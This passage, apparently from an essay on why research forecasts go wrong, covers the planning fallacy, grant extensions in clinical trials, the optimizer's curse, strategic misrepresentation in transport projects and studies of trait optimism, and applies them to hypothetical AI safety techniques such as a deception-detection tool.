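Independence is a strong assumption. A team that is short of staff will probably be late at several stages, and when delays cluster in the same projects, more projects have no delays at all. In the extreme case, where any project with one late stage is late at all six, the chance of finishing on time is 90%. If no project has more than one late stage, it is 40%. For a real project with these stage probabilities, the chance is probably somewhat above 53%.

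This arithmetic explains why many projects are late, but not why the delays are so long. If a late stage takes an extra four months, the average project delay is 6 × 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 months, or 10% of the schedule. The thesis students took 64% longer than their best estimates. Delays that long require some stages to run very late, or the time allowed for each stage to be too short from the start. Very long delays are plausible because a four-month stage can finish at most four months early but can finish a year late.

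Researchers also often underestimate how long a study will take. For *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research*, White and Hind (2015) interviewed ten people who had run studies in British general practices. One investigator said that doctors had estimated they saw five or six suitable patients a month, but the study got only one or two, so it was going to take three times as long as planned. Researchers commonly estimate recruitment time by dividing the number of patients they need by the number they expect each month, so the estimate is only as accurate as that monthly figure.

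Kahneman and Tversky argue that when people add a margin for delays, they start from the original date and don't move far enough from it. Our researcher might add two months to the two years and feel cautious, even though the average delay was longer than that in the example where each stage had a 90% chance of going to plan.

By the same arithmetic, temperament could matter if it shifts people's estimates of each stage. An optimist who gives every stage a 95% chance and multiplies correctly gets 74% for the whole project, while a pessimist who gives every stage 85% gets 38%. They differ by ten points on each stage but by 36 points on whether the project will meet its date. If the true chance is 90% per stage, both are wrong. However, people who judge the project as a whole may never do this multiplication.

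### What grant extensions show

Outside the laboratory, the easiest sign of lateness to count is an extension, in which a funder gives a project more time, money or both. The best figures again come from British clinical trials. *What influences recruitment to randomised controlled trials?* (McDonald, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined multicenter trials that recruited patients between 1994 and 2002 and were funded by the Medical Research Council (MRC) or the Health Technology Assessment program (HTA), which pays for research for the National Health Service. *A reinvestigation of recruitment to randomised, controlled, multicenter trials* (Sully, Julious and Nicholl, 2013) did the same for 2002 to 2008.

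A later and larger review, *Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (Jacques, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), covers 388 trials reported between 1997 and 2020. The National Institute for Health Research, which now runs the HTA program, funded the trials. The review also summarizes an earlier review of 151 HTA trials. *Challenges in the execution of public health research* (Saxena, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes the 35 grants that an Indian fellowship program awarded for public health research.

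| Projects | What counts as late | Share late |
|---|---|---|
| MRC and HTA trials, 1994–2002 | Extension of time, money or both | 65 of 122 (53%) |
| MRC and HTA trials, 2002–2008 | Extension of time, money or both | 33 of 73 (45%) |
| HTA trials, 2004–2016 | Longer recruitment period | 49 of 151 (32%) |
| Indian public health grants, 2013–2021 | Request for more time without more money | 34 of 35 (97%) |

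The third row counts something narrower than the first two, so the falling British figures may not show progress. In the 1994–2002 group, 50 of the 65 extensions involved more money, compared with only 11 of the 33 in the 2002–2008 group, where the rest were for time alone. Most of the Indian projects were planned to last two years, and most requests were for six more months. Only one fellow in that program didn't ask for an extension, though the program is too small to represent research in general.

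Jacques and colleagues found that 245 of the 388 trials they studied reached their final recruitment target, but 79 of these had to extend recruitment to do it. Reaching the final target does not necessarily mean reaching the original one, because 118 of the 388 trials changed their target along the way, usually to a lower one.

An extension doesn't prove that anybody made a bad forecast. One of the four British trials in *Financial considerations in the conduct of multi-centre randomised controlled trials* planned on an extension from the beginning, because the team correctly expected to need more time than a five- or six-year grant would cover. *Bursaries, writing grants and fellowships* describes an Australian program in which the government limited every grant to one year, and about half of the 35 projects ran past the limit. Those researchers may never have expected to finish within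 a year.

In the United States, extending a research grant can take little more than paperwork. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, lets grant holders extend a project once by up to 12 months without extra money, according to its guidance. Columbia University's *No Cost Extensions* describes a similar rule at the National Science Foundation. In *Studying Acute Coronary Syndrome Through the World Wide Web*, an investigator with a three-year NIH study recalls that the first extension was "merely a signature on a form", while the second took two and a half months to get.

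Funders' policies also affect the number of extensions. In May 2025 the NIH switched off its online system for these extensions so that staff could check whether each project fitted the agency's priorities (NIH notice, 2025). It restored the system that August (NIH, *No-Cost Extension Functionality in eRA*, 2025). A drop in extensions during those months wouldn't mean that scientists were planning better. In the 2002–2008 group, 20 of the 31 HTA trials had extensions, compared with 12 of the 41 MRC trials. Sully and colleagues suggest that the HTA may be more willing to grant them, perhaps because of the kinds of trial it funds.

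Extension counts can also miss failed plans. Of the 39 trials in that group without an extension, 18 recruited fewer patients than originally planned. Some of them may have avoided an extension by accepting a smaller sample.

These figures record only official dates. A test of the planning fallacy also needs the date that researchers privately expected when the grant began, and none of the figures include it. Nearly all of them are about medicine and public health, and this section has no comparable figures for machine learning or alignment research. American funders' rules show that extensions are routine, but not how common they are.

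### Targets, changed plans and short tasks

Buehler and colleagues tested whether the dates students predicted were really targets they hoped to meet. They asked about 100 students when they would finish tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. They told some of the students that the purpose was to see how accurate their predictions were, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. On average, students were 74% sure of meeting the dates they gave for academic work, which suggests that they believed them, but they finished only 37% of it by then.

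The same study shows how much a forecast can differ from a deadline. Sixty-two of the students had an outside deadline for their academic work, on average 12.9 days away. On average, they predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline but only 39% met their own prediction, so judging them by deadlines alone would have hidden their optimism. Researchers at an AI company that meets its published deadlines may likewise have privately expected to finish much sooner, and those at a company that misses them may never have believed the dates.

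In the computer assignment experiment, students whose forecasts were later and more realistic finished at about the same time as the others. There was no sign that hopeful forecasts made students work faster, or that correcting them would slow students down. The deadline had a much larger effect, since students with two weeks took 9.1 days and students with one week took 4.3.

Changes of plan are a more serious problem when scoring forecasts. If a lab decides halfway through that its deception tool should also work on a stronger model, the original date was for an easier job, so missing it is weak evidence that the forecast was bad. Cutting the planned work can also make a project look more punctual than it was. Young, Raftery and colleagues (2013), in *Do NIHR health technology assessment randomised clinical trials perform as well as expected?*, found that a third of HTA trials published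 between 1999 and 2011 changed their planned number of patients after starting, and more than 80% of those reduced it. Forecasters can't foresee every change, but an outside view based on the original plans of past projects automatically allows for how common changes are.

People sometimes overestimate how long very short tasks will take, such as ones that last a few minutes. This is consistent with the student experiments, which measured when people finished, including the time they spent on other things. Students who finished a one-hour assignment a day later than predicted probably started later than they expected, rather than underestimating the work by a day. Similarly, a researcher could correctly estimate that an experiment needs two weeks of work and still be wrong by three months about when it will be done.

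### Late and failed are different outcomes

One of the trials in *Financial considerations in the conduct of multi-centre randomised controlled trials* planned to recruit 2,100 patients in three years. It recruited 2,135, but took three and a half years. Recording its forecast only as "missed" would hide the fact that it reached its recruitment target.

A deception-detection tool that works after three years may be useless if companies have already spent a year relying on the models it was meant to check. But a tool that isn't working after two years may still work later. In the earlier made-up example, the tool had about a 40% chance of working by the date. Without the 60% for timing, it had a 66.5% chance (0.95 × 0.70) of working eventually.

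If the date passes without success, the chance that the tool will work eventually falls from 66.5% to

(0.665 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.399) ≈ 0.44

On these numbers, it would be too pessimistic for a funder to treat the missed date as proof that the technique has failed, but too optimistic to still put the chance of eventual success at 66.5%.

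## Selection and incentives that produce the same errors as optimism

A group's estimates can be too high even if nobody is an optimist or plans badly. This can happen whenever people choose what to work on by how promising it looks, because some options look best only by chance.

### Why the best-looking technique disappoints

Suppose a lab tests ten tools for detecting deceptive answers and wants to develop the best one. Tools of this kind catch 50% of lies on average, and their true rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The lab tests each tool on a limited set of lies, so each score includes some luck, also with a standard deviation of 10 points. The test is unbiased, so each tool's average score over many repeats with fresh lies would match its true rate.

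If we count 10 points as one unit and measure from the average tool, the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the luck adds another variance of 1. The scores therefore have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking tool scores about

1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2

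Real differences and luck contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's lead. The winner is therefore really worth about 1.1. In percentages, it seems to catch 72% of lies and actually catches 61%, although every single estimate was unbiased. The more tools the lab tests, the bigger the gap:

| Tools tested | Average score of the best-looking tool | Its average true rate |
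|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62% | 56% |
| 10 | 72% | 61% |
| 30 | 79% | 64% |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions. It is smaller when the options' true values differ a lot, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen. But it shrinks more slowly than the paper first reported. For three options one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 units rather than 0.22, according to a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

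The lab should still choose the tool with the highest score. A tool picked at random would catch 50% of lies on average, and the truly best of the ten would catch about 65%. The only mistake is taking the 72% at face value, and a pessimist who does so makes the same error as an optimist. If the lab knew how noisy its test was, it could halve each score's distance from 50%, which would leave the ranking unchanged and give an accurate estimate of 61% for the winner.

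The same arithmetic makes the worst-scoring of the ten tools look worse than it is. It seems to catch 28% of lies but really catches about 39%, so a critic who cites it as typical of such tools is too pessimistic even about that tool. This error is also less likely to be discovered. The lab will find out that its favorite is worse than it looked, but it will probably never test the rejected tool again.

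Judgments of research can be very noisy. In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, concluded that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.546 between the two committees' scores. Two independent tests of the tools in the example would have a correlation of 0.5, so the example's assumption of as much luck as real difference is reasonable, at least for papers. It may even understate the role of luck, since two committees that fall for the same flaw will agree with each other.

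### Choosing techniques and choosing people

Researchers usually choose their own techniques. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that rational people who start with different beliefs tend to be too optimistic about what they choose. Someone looking for the action most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances they overestimate than one they underestimate.

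If ten researchers each work on the technique they rate highest, each will tend to overrate their own technique and find their colleagues surprisingly skeptical of it. The colleagues may be skeptical without being pessimists, since they chose other work partly because they rated this technique lower.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that when estimators have different biases, picking the highest estimate also selects for bias. This applies to a funder choosing between researchers. Suppose ten researchers each propose one tool. They differ in habitual optimism as much as the tools differ in quality, and the optimists and pessimists cancel out on average. The tool in the most impressive proposal will then have a claimed detection rate of about 77% but an actual rate of 59%. Half of the 18-point gap comes from luck in the test and half from the researcher's habitual optimism. Selection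 and temperament can therefore both contribute to the same error, and a funder can end up with overly optimistic grant winners even when the applicants are balanced as a group.

People could in theory correct for all this, but auction experiments suggest that they often don't. *Decision System Engineering* cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites a result in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made some profit, as one would expect if the winner is whoever overestimates most.

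### Forecasts meant to win approval

Some forecasts are too favorable because the forecaster deliberately distorts them to gain an advantage, such as getting a project approved. This is called *strategic misrepresentation*. The best-known evidence comes from transport projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%.

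Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that the forecasting errors were mostly lies. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, and forecasters who were merely optimistic should have learned from experience, but estimates had not improved in 70 years. They also relied on interviews in which planners, engineers and economists told Martin Wachs, a transport planning researcher, that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. Wachs acknowledged that most of this evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues didn't claim final proof.

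One-sided errors don't prove optimism, because selection can produce them even when estimates are unbiased. In *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) took 461 road and rail projects that were competing for a place in Sweden's national plan and treated their listed costs and benefits as the true values. They then added random errors that averaged zero and had a simulated planner choose the 100 projects that seemed to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, the chosen projects went over budget by about 15% on average. At 50%, the average overrun was about 30%, which is close to what Flyvbjerg and colleagues found in real projects.

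Selection could also explain why the estimates never improved, since each generation of planners would still favor projects that looked cheap. However, Eliasson and Fosgerau chose the size of the errors in their simulation, so it shows only that selection could produce such overruns. They say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

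When projects that compete for money go over budget, the cause may be exaggeration or selection. American cities compete for a limited pot of federal transit grants, so a city that gives an honest estimate may lose to one that doesn't. Most US highway money goes to states by formula, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that this may be why roads went over budget by 20%, compared with 45% for rail. But competition also means more selection, which would increase overruns even if every city were honest. Likewise, if a research funder accepts one proposal in ten and the winners disappoint, they may have exaggerated or just been lucky.

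Other researchers dispute the size of the overruns as well as their cause. In TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui call the 2002 sample unrepresentative and say it is unclear which estimate it used as the starting point. The measured overrun depends heavily on that choice. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed Swedish projects from 2010 to 2022 and found that costs rose mainly during planning, and by only about 7% after the final go-ahead. Similarly, a researcher's estimate in a grant proposal may be much less reliable than the same researcher's estimate just before a company deploys the technique.

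Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, recounts discussing with Daniel Kahneman whether optimism or deception was to blame. They agreed that both were. They expected honest bias to dominate when little is at stake, and deliberate distortion to matter more as money and political pressure grow. On that view, optimism would be the bigger concern in a graduate student's estimate, and deliberate distortion the bigger concern in a company's statement just before a product launch.

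### New methods in their authors' hands

Selective reporting lies somewhere between selection and deception. If a team tries its method on eight datasets and writes up only the five with the best results, every number in the paper may be correct, but the method will look better than it is.

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, measured how much better new methods look in the papers that introduce them. They studied software that cleans raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA at about 450,000 sites. A team introducing a new method usually compares it with an older one, and other people with no stake in the result often compare the same two methods in later papers. Buchka and colleagues found 27 relevant papers and checked how often the newer method performed better.

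| | In the paper introducing the newer method | In later papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ranking of the two methods | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Individual tests within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

Ties count as half a win. The comparison uses the same pairs of methods, so the gap can't be explained just by newer methods being better. Newer methods do seem somewhat better, since they won more than half of the neutral comparisons. But nearly all papers rank their own method first, so a reader learns little when one does.

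The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Buchka and colleagues didn't search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced the methods and expected to find a bias. They couldn't calculate confidence intervals because many of the comparisons came from the same papers, and they counted only wins and losses, not how large the differences were.

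The gap also has several possible causes. Authors may choose favorable datasets, or look for a bug when their own method does badly but accept a bad result from a rival's. They may try several versions and publish the best one, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Some of the gap may not be bias. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, point to differences in expertise and field of application as well as partiality. Authors know how to use their own method, and they may test it on the kind of data they built it for. In that case the method does work for them but works less well for other people or on other data, which for an alignment technique is a failure to generalize.

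### How this might apply to safety research

Selection and incentives could both plausibly make safety researchers' estimates too high. A company that sells an AI model benefits if customers and regulators believe its safety techniques work. Researchers who stick with a technique for years are usually the ones who believed in it from the start.

But safety research may also attract people because they are worried. Suppose many people independently estimate the chance that alignment will succeed, the right answer is 50%, and their errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the most worried tenth join the field, their average estimate will be about 32%, even though none of them is pessimistic by temperament.

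This example is deliberately simple, and the real effect may be smaller. People who think alignment is hopeless have little reason to work on it, and others may join because the problems are interesting or the pay is good. People may also become worried because they have studied the subject more than others, in which case the field's gloom could be accurate. And someone can be too pessimistic about alignment as a whole but too optimistic about their own technique, and that optimism may be why they joined.

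Incentives can favor pessimism too. Advocacy groups that want stricter laws and charities raising money for safety research may gain from stressing how little works. A researcher who breaks a well-known technique has a paper to publish, but may not have one if the attempt fails. Applying for a grant can encourage both errors, since the applicant has to argue that existing techniques are inadequate and that the new one is promising.

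| Possible cause | Likely error in safety research | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers choose the technique they rate highest | Too optimistic about their own technique | Mathematical argument, simulation of transport projects |
| Funders choose the most impressive proposals | Too optimistic about funded techniques | Mathematical argument, auction experiments |
| Companies overstate what works | Too optimistic in public | Interviews with transport planners |
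| Authors report their best results | Too optimistic about new techniques | Neutral comparisons in bioinformatics |
| Worried people join the field | Too pessimistic about alignment as a whole | None here beyond the arithmetic of selection |
| Advocates and fundraisers stress failures | Too pessimistic in public | None here, though the motive resembles that of the planners |
| Critics publish the most striking failures | Too pessimistic about the techniques they attack | None here beyond the arithmetic of selection |

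Every row is still conjecture when applied to safety research. Other fields provide better evidence for the optimistic errors than for the pessimistic ones, but that may be partly because optimistic errors are easier to study. Anyone can compare the final cost of a finished railway with its estimate, but there is no final cost to check if planners wrongly rejected the railway.

### How to tell these causes from temperament

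Paying people for accurate private forecasts would help to detect strategic misrepresentation. The researcher would give an estimate that no funder or employer ever sees, and would earn more for a lower Brier score. Someone who believes that the chance of success is *p* but states *r* should expect a score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The last term is the penalty for misstating the belief, and it is zero only for an honest answer. If researchers' private forecasts are much lower than their public statements, incentives explain the difference. If the private forecasts are just as high, deliberate exaggeration is unlikely, though someone who has promoted a technique for years may have come to believe their own exaggerated claims.

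To test for selection, a lab could record forecasts for all ten of its candidate tools and later retest each one, including those it rejected. If selection is the only source of error, the forecasts will be about right on average, and only the forecast for the chosen tool will be clearly too high. Optimism among the researchers should also raise the forecasts for the rejected tools.

Assigning projects at random would go further, because it would stop researchers from picking the ones they overrate. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) used random assignment in language model research, comparing reviewers' scores for ideas before and after other researchers carried them out. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), 43 researchers each received a random idea, written by either a person or a language model, and spent about 100 hours on it. Reviewers then judged the finished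 projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

The human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness after testing, while the language models' ideas lost between 1.0 and 1.9 points on a ten-point scale. Reviewers had therefore overrated the language models' ideas, even though they had neither proposed them nor had to carry them out. Scores before and after testing were also only weakly related in most cases, which suggests that judgments of untested ideas are noisy enough for the optimizer's curse to matter.

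The 43 researchers in that study weren't asked how well they expected their projects to go. A version for alignment could assign techniques at random, ask researchers for a forecast before work begins, and use a questionnaire to measure their general outlook. Random assignment would spread the good techniques evenly between optimists and pessimists, so a consistent difference between their forecasts couldn't come from their choice of techniques.

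Some evidence suggests that selection and incentives don't fully explain why people underestimate how long work will take. The students in Buehler and colleagues' study hadn't chosen their computer assignment and had no funder to impress, but those who only made a forecast still finished later, on average, than they predicted. Either temperament or ordinary planning habits could explain this.

Testing for self-selection into safety research would require a longer study that asked students about alignment before they chose a career and again some years later. If those who entered the field were already more pessimistic than their classmates, self-selection would be the likelier explanation. If they became more pessimistic only afterwards, the cause could be what they learned or the influence of the people around them.

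## Whether an optimistic temperament predicts forecasting errors

The students who finished their computer assignment late may have been optimists by temperament, or they may have planned the way most people do. To find out, researchers have to measure temperament separately from the forecast, then check whether people with more optimistic scores make larger errors. Psychologists have measured optimism in many studies of health and well-being, but they have seldom compared it with forecasting errors. Halkjelsvik, Rognaldsen and Teigen (2012), in *Desire for control and optimistic time predictions*, say that few studies have investigated individual differences in time predictions. Jørgensen and Faugli, in *Prediction of Overoptimistic Predictions*, looked for earlier research on using optimism questionnaires to pick realistic forecasters and found none.

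### What the optimism questionnaire measures

The most common measure of dispositional optimism is the *Life Orientation Test-Revised* (LOT-R), which has ten statements. Three are optimistic, such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best." Three are pessimistic, and the other four are fillers that don't count. People rate each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the total is

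LOT-R score = *O* + (12 − *P*)

where *O* is the sum of the three optimistic ratings and *P* the sum of the three pessimistic ones. Scores therefore run from 0 to 24. According to the University of Miami's *LOT-R (Life Orientation Test-Revised)*, its developers revised an earlier version mainly because some of the old statements weren't explicitly about the future.

Hinz, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) gave the LOT-R optimism questionnaire twice, six years apart, to 4,965 adults in Leipzig, Germany (*Temporal stability of optimism and pessimism (LOT-R) over 6 years*). The average score was 16.65 the first time, above the midpoint of 12, with a standard deviation of 3.7. The correlation between people's two scores was 0.61. If scores are normally distributed, about 71% of the people in the more optimistic half would still be in that half six years later. *Loneliness and Optimism among Polish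 Nursing Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports similar correlations in student samples, from 0.56 to 0.79 over periods of 4 to 28 months.

Optimism is fairly stable, but it does change. People in Leipzig who became more satisfied with their lives also tended to become more optimistic (the two changes had a correlation of 0.31). A researcher's optimism score from several years ago might therefore be a poor measure of their outlook today.

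Optimism and pessimism are also not simple opposites. If they were, and the questionnaire measured them perfectly, the correlation between its two halves would be −1. In Leipzig it was −0.24 the first time and −0.36 the second. A middling score can describe quite different people. Someone who strongly agrees with all six statements scores 12, as does someone who strongly disagrees with all six or has no opinion on any of them.

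People who dropped out of the Leipzig study before the second round had scored slightly lower in the first (15.82 on average, compared with 16.65 for those who stayed). The difference adds a little to the suspicion that more hopeful clinical investigators were more likely to answer the survey about their trials.

### Why the trait may hardly show in a single forecast

A general outlook is only one of many influences on what someone says about a particular technique. Researchers have read different papers and remember different failures, and some of them have just had a bad week in the lab. Suppose that differences in outlook shift researchers' forecasts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that everything else shifts them with a standard deviation of 20. The correlation between outlook and a forecast about one technique is then

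5 / √(5² + 20²) ≈ 0.24

Now suppose that each researcher assesses 20 techniques and we average the forecasts. If the other influences are independent from one technique to the next, they mostly cancel out, and their standard deviation falls to 20/√20, or about 4.5 points. The correlation becomes

5 / √(5² + 4.5²) ≈ 0.75

An optimistic temperament has the same effect on each forecast whether a researcher makes one forecast or many. A study that asks each person for one forecast could easily miss this effect, but a funder who relies on the same researcher for years would be affected by it repeatedly.

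Measurement error in the questionnaire weakens the observed correlation further. In Leipzig, the LOT-R scored 0.66 and 0.73 on a common measure of internal consistency, or how closely answers to a questionnaire's statements correlate, where 1 is perfect. If its reliability is about 0.7, the correlation that a study would observe for a single forecast falls from 0.24 to about 0.24 × √0.7, or 0.20. So we should expect a weak correlation even if temperament has a real effect. But the effect in this example is also small, at 5 points, compared with the 59 points by which clinical investigators overestimated their chances of finishing on time.

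### When a higher forecast is a worse one

Suppose that optimists give each of ten techniques a 70% chance of working and pessimists give each a 40% chance. If someone gives every technique the same probability *p*, and a share *s* of them work, the average Brier score is

*s*(1 − *s*) + (*p* − *s*)²

| Techniques that work | Optimists' score | Pessimists' score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
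| 5 of 10 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A lower score is better, so the pessimists win if five or fewer techniques work and the optimists win if six or more do. The break-even point is a success rate of 55%, halfway between the two forecasts. A psychologist who ran this study in a field where three in ten techniques work would report that optimists are bad forecasters, but could get the same answers from the same people and report the opposite in a field where seven in ten work.

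Ten outcomes may not be enough to show whether optimists or pessimists forecast more accurately. If each technique independently has a 50% chance of working, the pessimists' forecast of 40% is closer than the optimists' 70%. But there is about a 38% chance that at least six of the ten will work, in which case the optimists will score better.

Researchers can test whether temperament shifts forecasts before anyone knows which techniques work, as long as everyone forecasts the same techniques. Measuring how wrong the forecasts are requires waiting for the outcomes. Suppose optimists give ten techniques an average 70% chance of working and pessimists give them 40%. If three work, the optimists are 40 points too high and the pessimists 10 points too high. If seven work, the optimists are right and the pessimists are 30 points too low. The gap between the two groups is 30 points in both cases.

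### Tests on software engineers

Software engineers are a good group to test because they regularly estimate their own work and often get it wrong. Jørgensen and Faugli put the average cost overrun of software projects at about 30%. They asked 14 senior project managers at a Norwegian company to read the specification for a real project and estimate how many hours it would take. The managers then filled in the LOT-R. More optimistic managers tended to give slightly lower estimates (the correlation between optimism and estimated hours was −0.17), but with 14 people this could easily be chance.

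In *Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions*, Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke report the same experiment and a larger one, in which 76 software professionals bid for a project to scan and store about 1,000 paper documents. They also hired 20 professionals to estimate and then complete five programming tasks, which took each person about 30 to 60 hours in total.

For every possible pair of people, they guessed that the one with the more optimistic score would also make the more optimistic forecast. Their measure, the *hit rate*, is how often this guess was right, so 50% is no better than chance.

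| Predictor | Forecasters | Forecast | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOT-R | 14 project managers | Hours for one project | 56% |
| LOT-R | 76 professionals | Bid for one project | 60% |
| How optimistic people say their estimates are | 20 professionals | Hours for five tasks | 56% |
| Confidence in their own estimates on the first three tasks | 20 professionals | Hours for the last two tasks | 61% |
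| Optimism of their estimates for the first three tasks | 20 professionals | Hours for the last two tasks | 68% |

A hit rate *h* can be converted into an approximate correlation, assuming normal distributions, with the formula

*r* = sin(π(*h* − 0.5))

For the LOT-R, this gives correlations of about 0.19 and 0.31. A correlation of 0.31 means the trait accounts for about 10% of the variation in people's bids. If optimism were unrelated to the forecasts, the hit rate would usually fall within about 8 points of 50% for 76 people, and within about 20 points for 14. So the bidding experiment provides decent evidence of a weak relationship, and the experiment with the project managers provides almost none.

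Even the bidding result may not be about forecasting. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that people who bid less expected the work to take less time, but an optimist might bid low for another reason, such as expecting to win more business from the client later. The researchers also never compared the bids with what the work would have cost.

The project managers' estimates can be compared roughly with the outcome, because the manager in charge expected, while the work was still under way, that it would take between 1,700 and 2,200 hours. The estimates appear on a chart that runs from 1,500 to 7,500 hours, which suggests that the lowest, most optimistic ones may have been the most accurate. If so, choosing the least optimistic manager would have made the company's estimate worse. Jørgensen and Faugli say that the highest predictions may be the most realistic, which is hard to reconcile with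 these numbers.

The programmers' own record was the best predictor, with an accuracy of 68%, which Jørgensen and colleagues treat as a possible ceiling. On that view, a questionnaire with an accuracy of 60% would capture about (60 − 50)/(68 − 50), or 56%, of the consistent part of a person's optimism. But the 60% comes from people bidding for a project, and the 68% comes from different people estimating their own programming. With only 20 programmers, the ceiling could also be much higher or lower.

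Software professionals also don't seem to be unusually optimistic. The average LOT-R score of the 76 bidders, converted to the 24-point scale, was about 16.8, almost the same as that of the adults in Leipzig. A profession can apparently overrun its budgets by 30% on average without its members being more optimistic than other people.

Another experiment used a different questionnaire, about how people explain good and bad events. People score as optimistic if they attribute their successes to lasting qualities of their own and their failures to passing circumstances. Of 25 software engineering students at the University of Oslo, 15 scored as very pessimistic. Yet 16 of the 25 expected an A or a B in their course, and only nine got one. The most pessimistic student predicted an A and received a D. The questionnaire's hit rate for these early predictions was 54%.

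In *Time Predictions*, a book on estimating how long work takes, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) conclude that trait optimism is related only weakly, if at all, to overoptimistic predictions, which they found surprising. For time predictions, however, they rely on the study by Jørgensen and colleagues, so the book adds no independent evidence. In sum, one experiment with 76 people found a weak link between trait optimism and low bids, and nobody has yet followed a large group of optimists and pessimists through many forecasts to see how the forecasts turned out.

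### Traits that change the result as well as the forecast

An error is the gap between a forecast and a result, so a trait that raises both by the same amount leaves the error unchanged. In health research, for example, Radcliffe and Klein (2002), in *Dispositional, Unrealistic, and Comparative Optimism*, studied 146 middle-aged adults and found that dispositional optimists tended to rate their risk of a heart attack as lower than other people's. Some of these optimists may have been right, since Hinz and colleagues note that many studies link optimism with better health. An overview that Jørgensen and Faugli cite also found that dispositional optimism isn't strongly correlated with rating one's own prospects as better than other people's.

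The same problem arises when researchers forecast their own projects, since optimists may be more persistent than pessimists or take on harder problems. Comparing the two groups' forecasts therefore gives little evidence of who is biased unless someone also records how the projects turned out.

Living for the moment seems more likely than optimism to produce forecasting errors. In *On the distinction between yuppies and hippies*, Pezzo, Litman and Pezzo asked 184 people to predict when they would finish either a desirable or an undesirable task, and distinguished "yuppie" traits, such as being hard-working and goal-oriented, from "hippie" traits, such as living for the moment. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, people who enjoy the present and don't worry much about the future tend to predict that they will finish boring tasks relatively early, but they actually finish later than others.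 Both tendencies widen the gap between forecast and result.

Careful, diligent people tend to allow themselves more time. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen say that this sometimes prevents underestimates and sometimes leads to overestimates, as in the example of the ten techniques. Neither intelligence nor gender seems to matter much for time predictions. The evidence on gender is indirect. Most studies don't report a comparison, and researchers would probably have published a clear difference if they had found one.

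Forecasting tournaments offer much larger samples. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his team recruited thousands of highly educated people to answer questions about world events, such as whether the euro would rise above $1.40 by a certain date. After a year, the team picked out the most accurate forecasters and called them *superforecasters*. The superforecasters stayed well ahead of the other contestants for the next two years and beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information.

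According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, the superforecasters stood out for being highly motivated, intelligent, knowledgeable and open-minded, for thinking in probabilities, and for willingly admitting mistakes. Optimism isn't on the list, but it may still have mattered, because the list can include only traits that somebody looked at. The forecasting tournament may also be a poor place to look for an effect of optimism. A researcher who has spent three years on a deception tool cares whether it works, but most contestants presumably didn't care whether the euro reached $1.40, so it is unclear which answer an optimist should have favored.

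### Wanting one particular outcome

Caring about an outcome may contribute more to forecasting errors than having an optimistic temperament. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which American football supporters predicted results for 17 weeks. They consistently expected their own team to win more often than it did, even when they could earn money for accurate predictions. They were as optimistic at the end of the season as at the start, despite seeing the results every week.

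Wishes had almost no effect on the probabilities people gave in the chance-event experiments that Krizan and Windschitl reviewed. But football isn't pure chance, and a supporter can always find some reason to expect a win, such as a returning player or an easy opponent. *On the psychology of self-prediction* describes one way wishes could affect forecasts, in which people focus selectively on information that supports the conclusion they prefer. Forecasts about alignment techniques leave at least as much room for this as football does, since the results are usually mixed.

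A supporter who overrates one team's chances in a match also underrates the other team's. Similarly, a researcher who badly wants one technique to succeed may be too pessimistic about its rivals, and a critic who has publicly predicted that a technique will fail has a reason to want it to fail. The LOT-R wouldn't reveal either bias, because someone can be gloomy about life in general and still be devoted to a football team.

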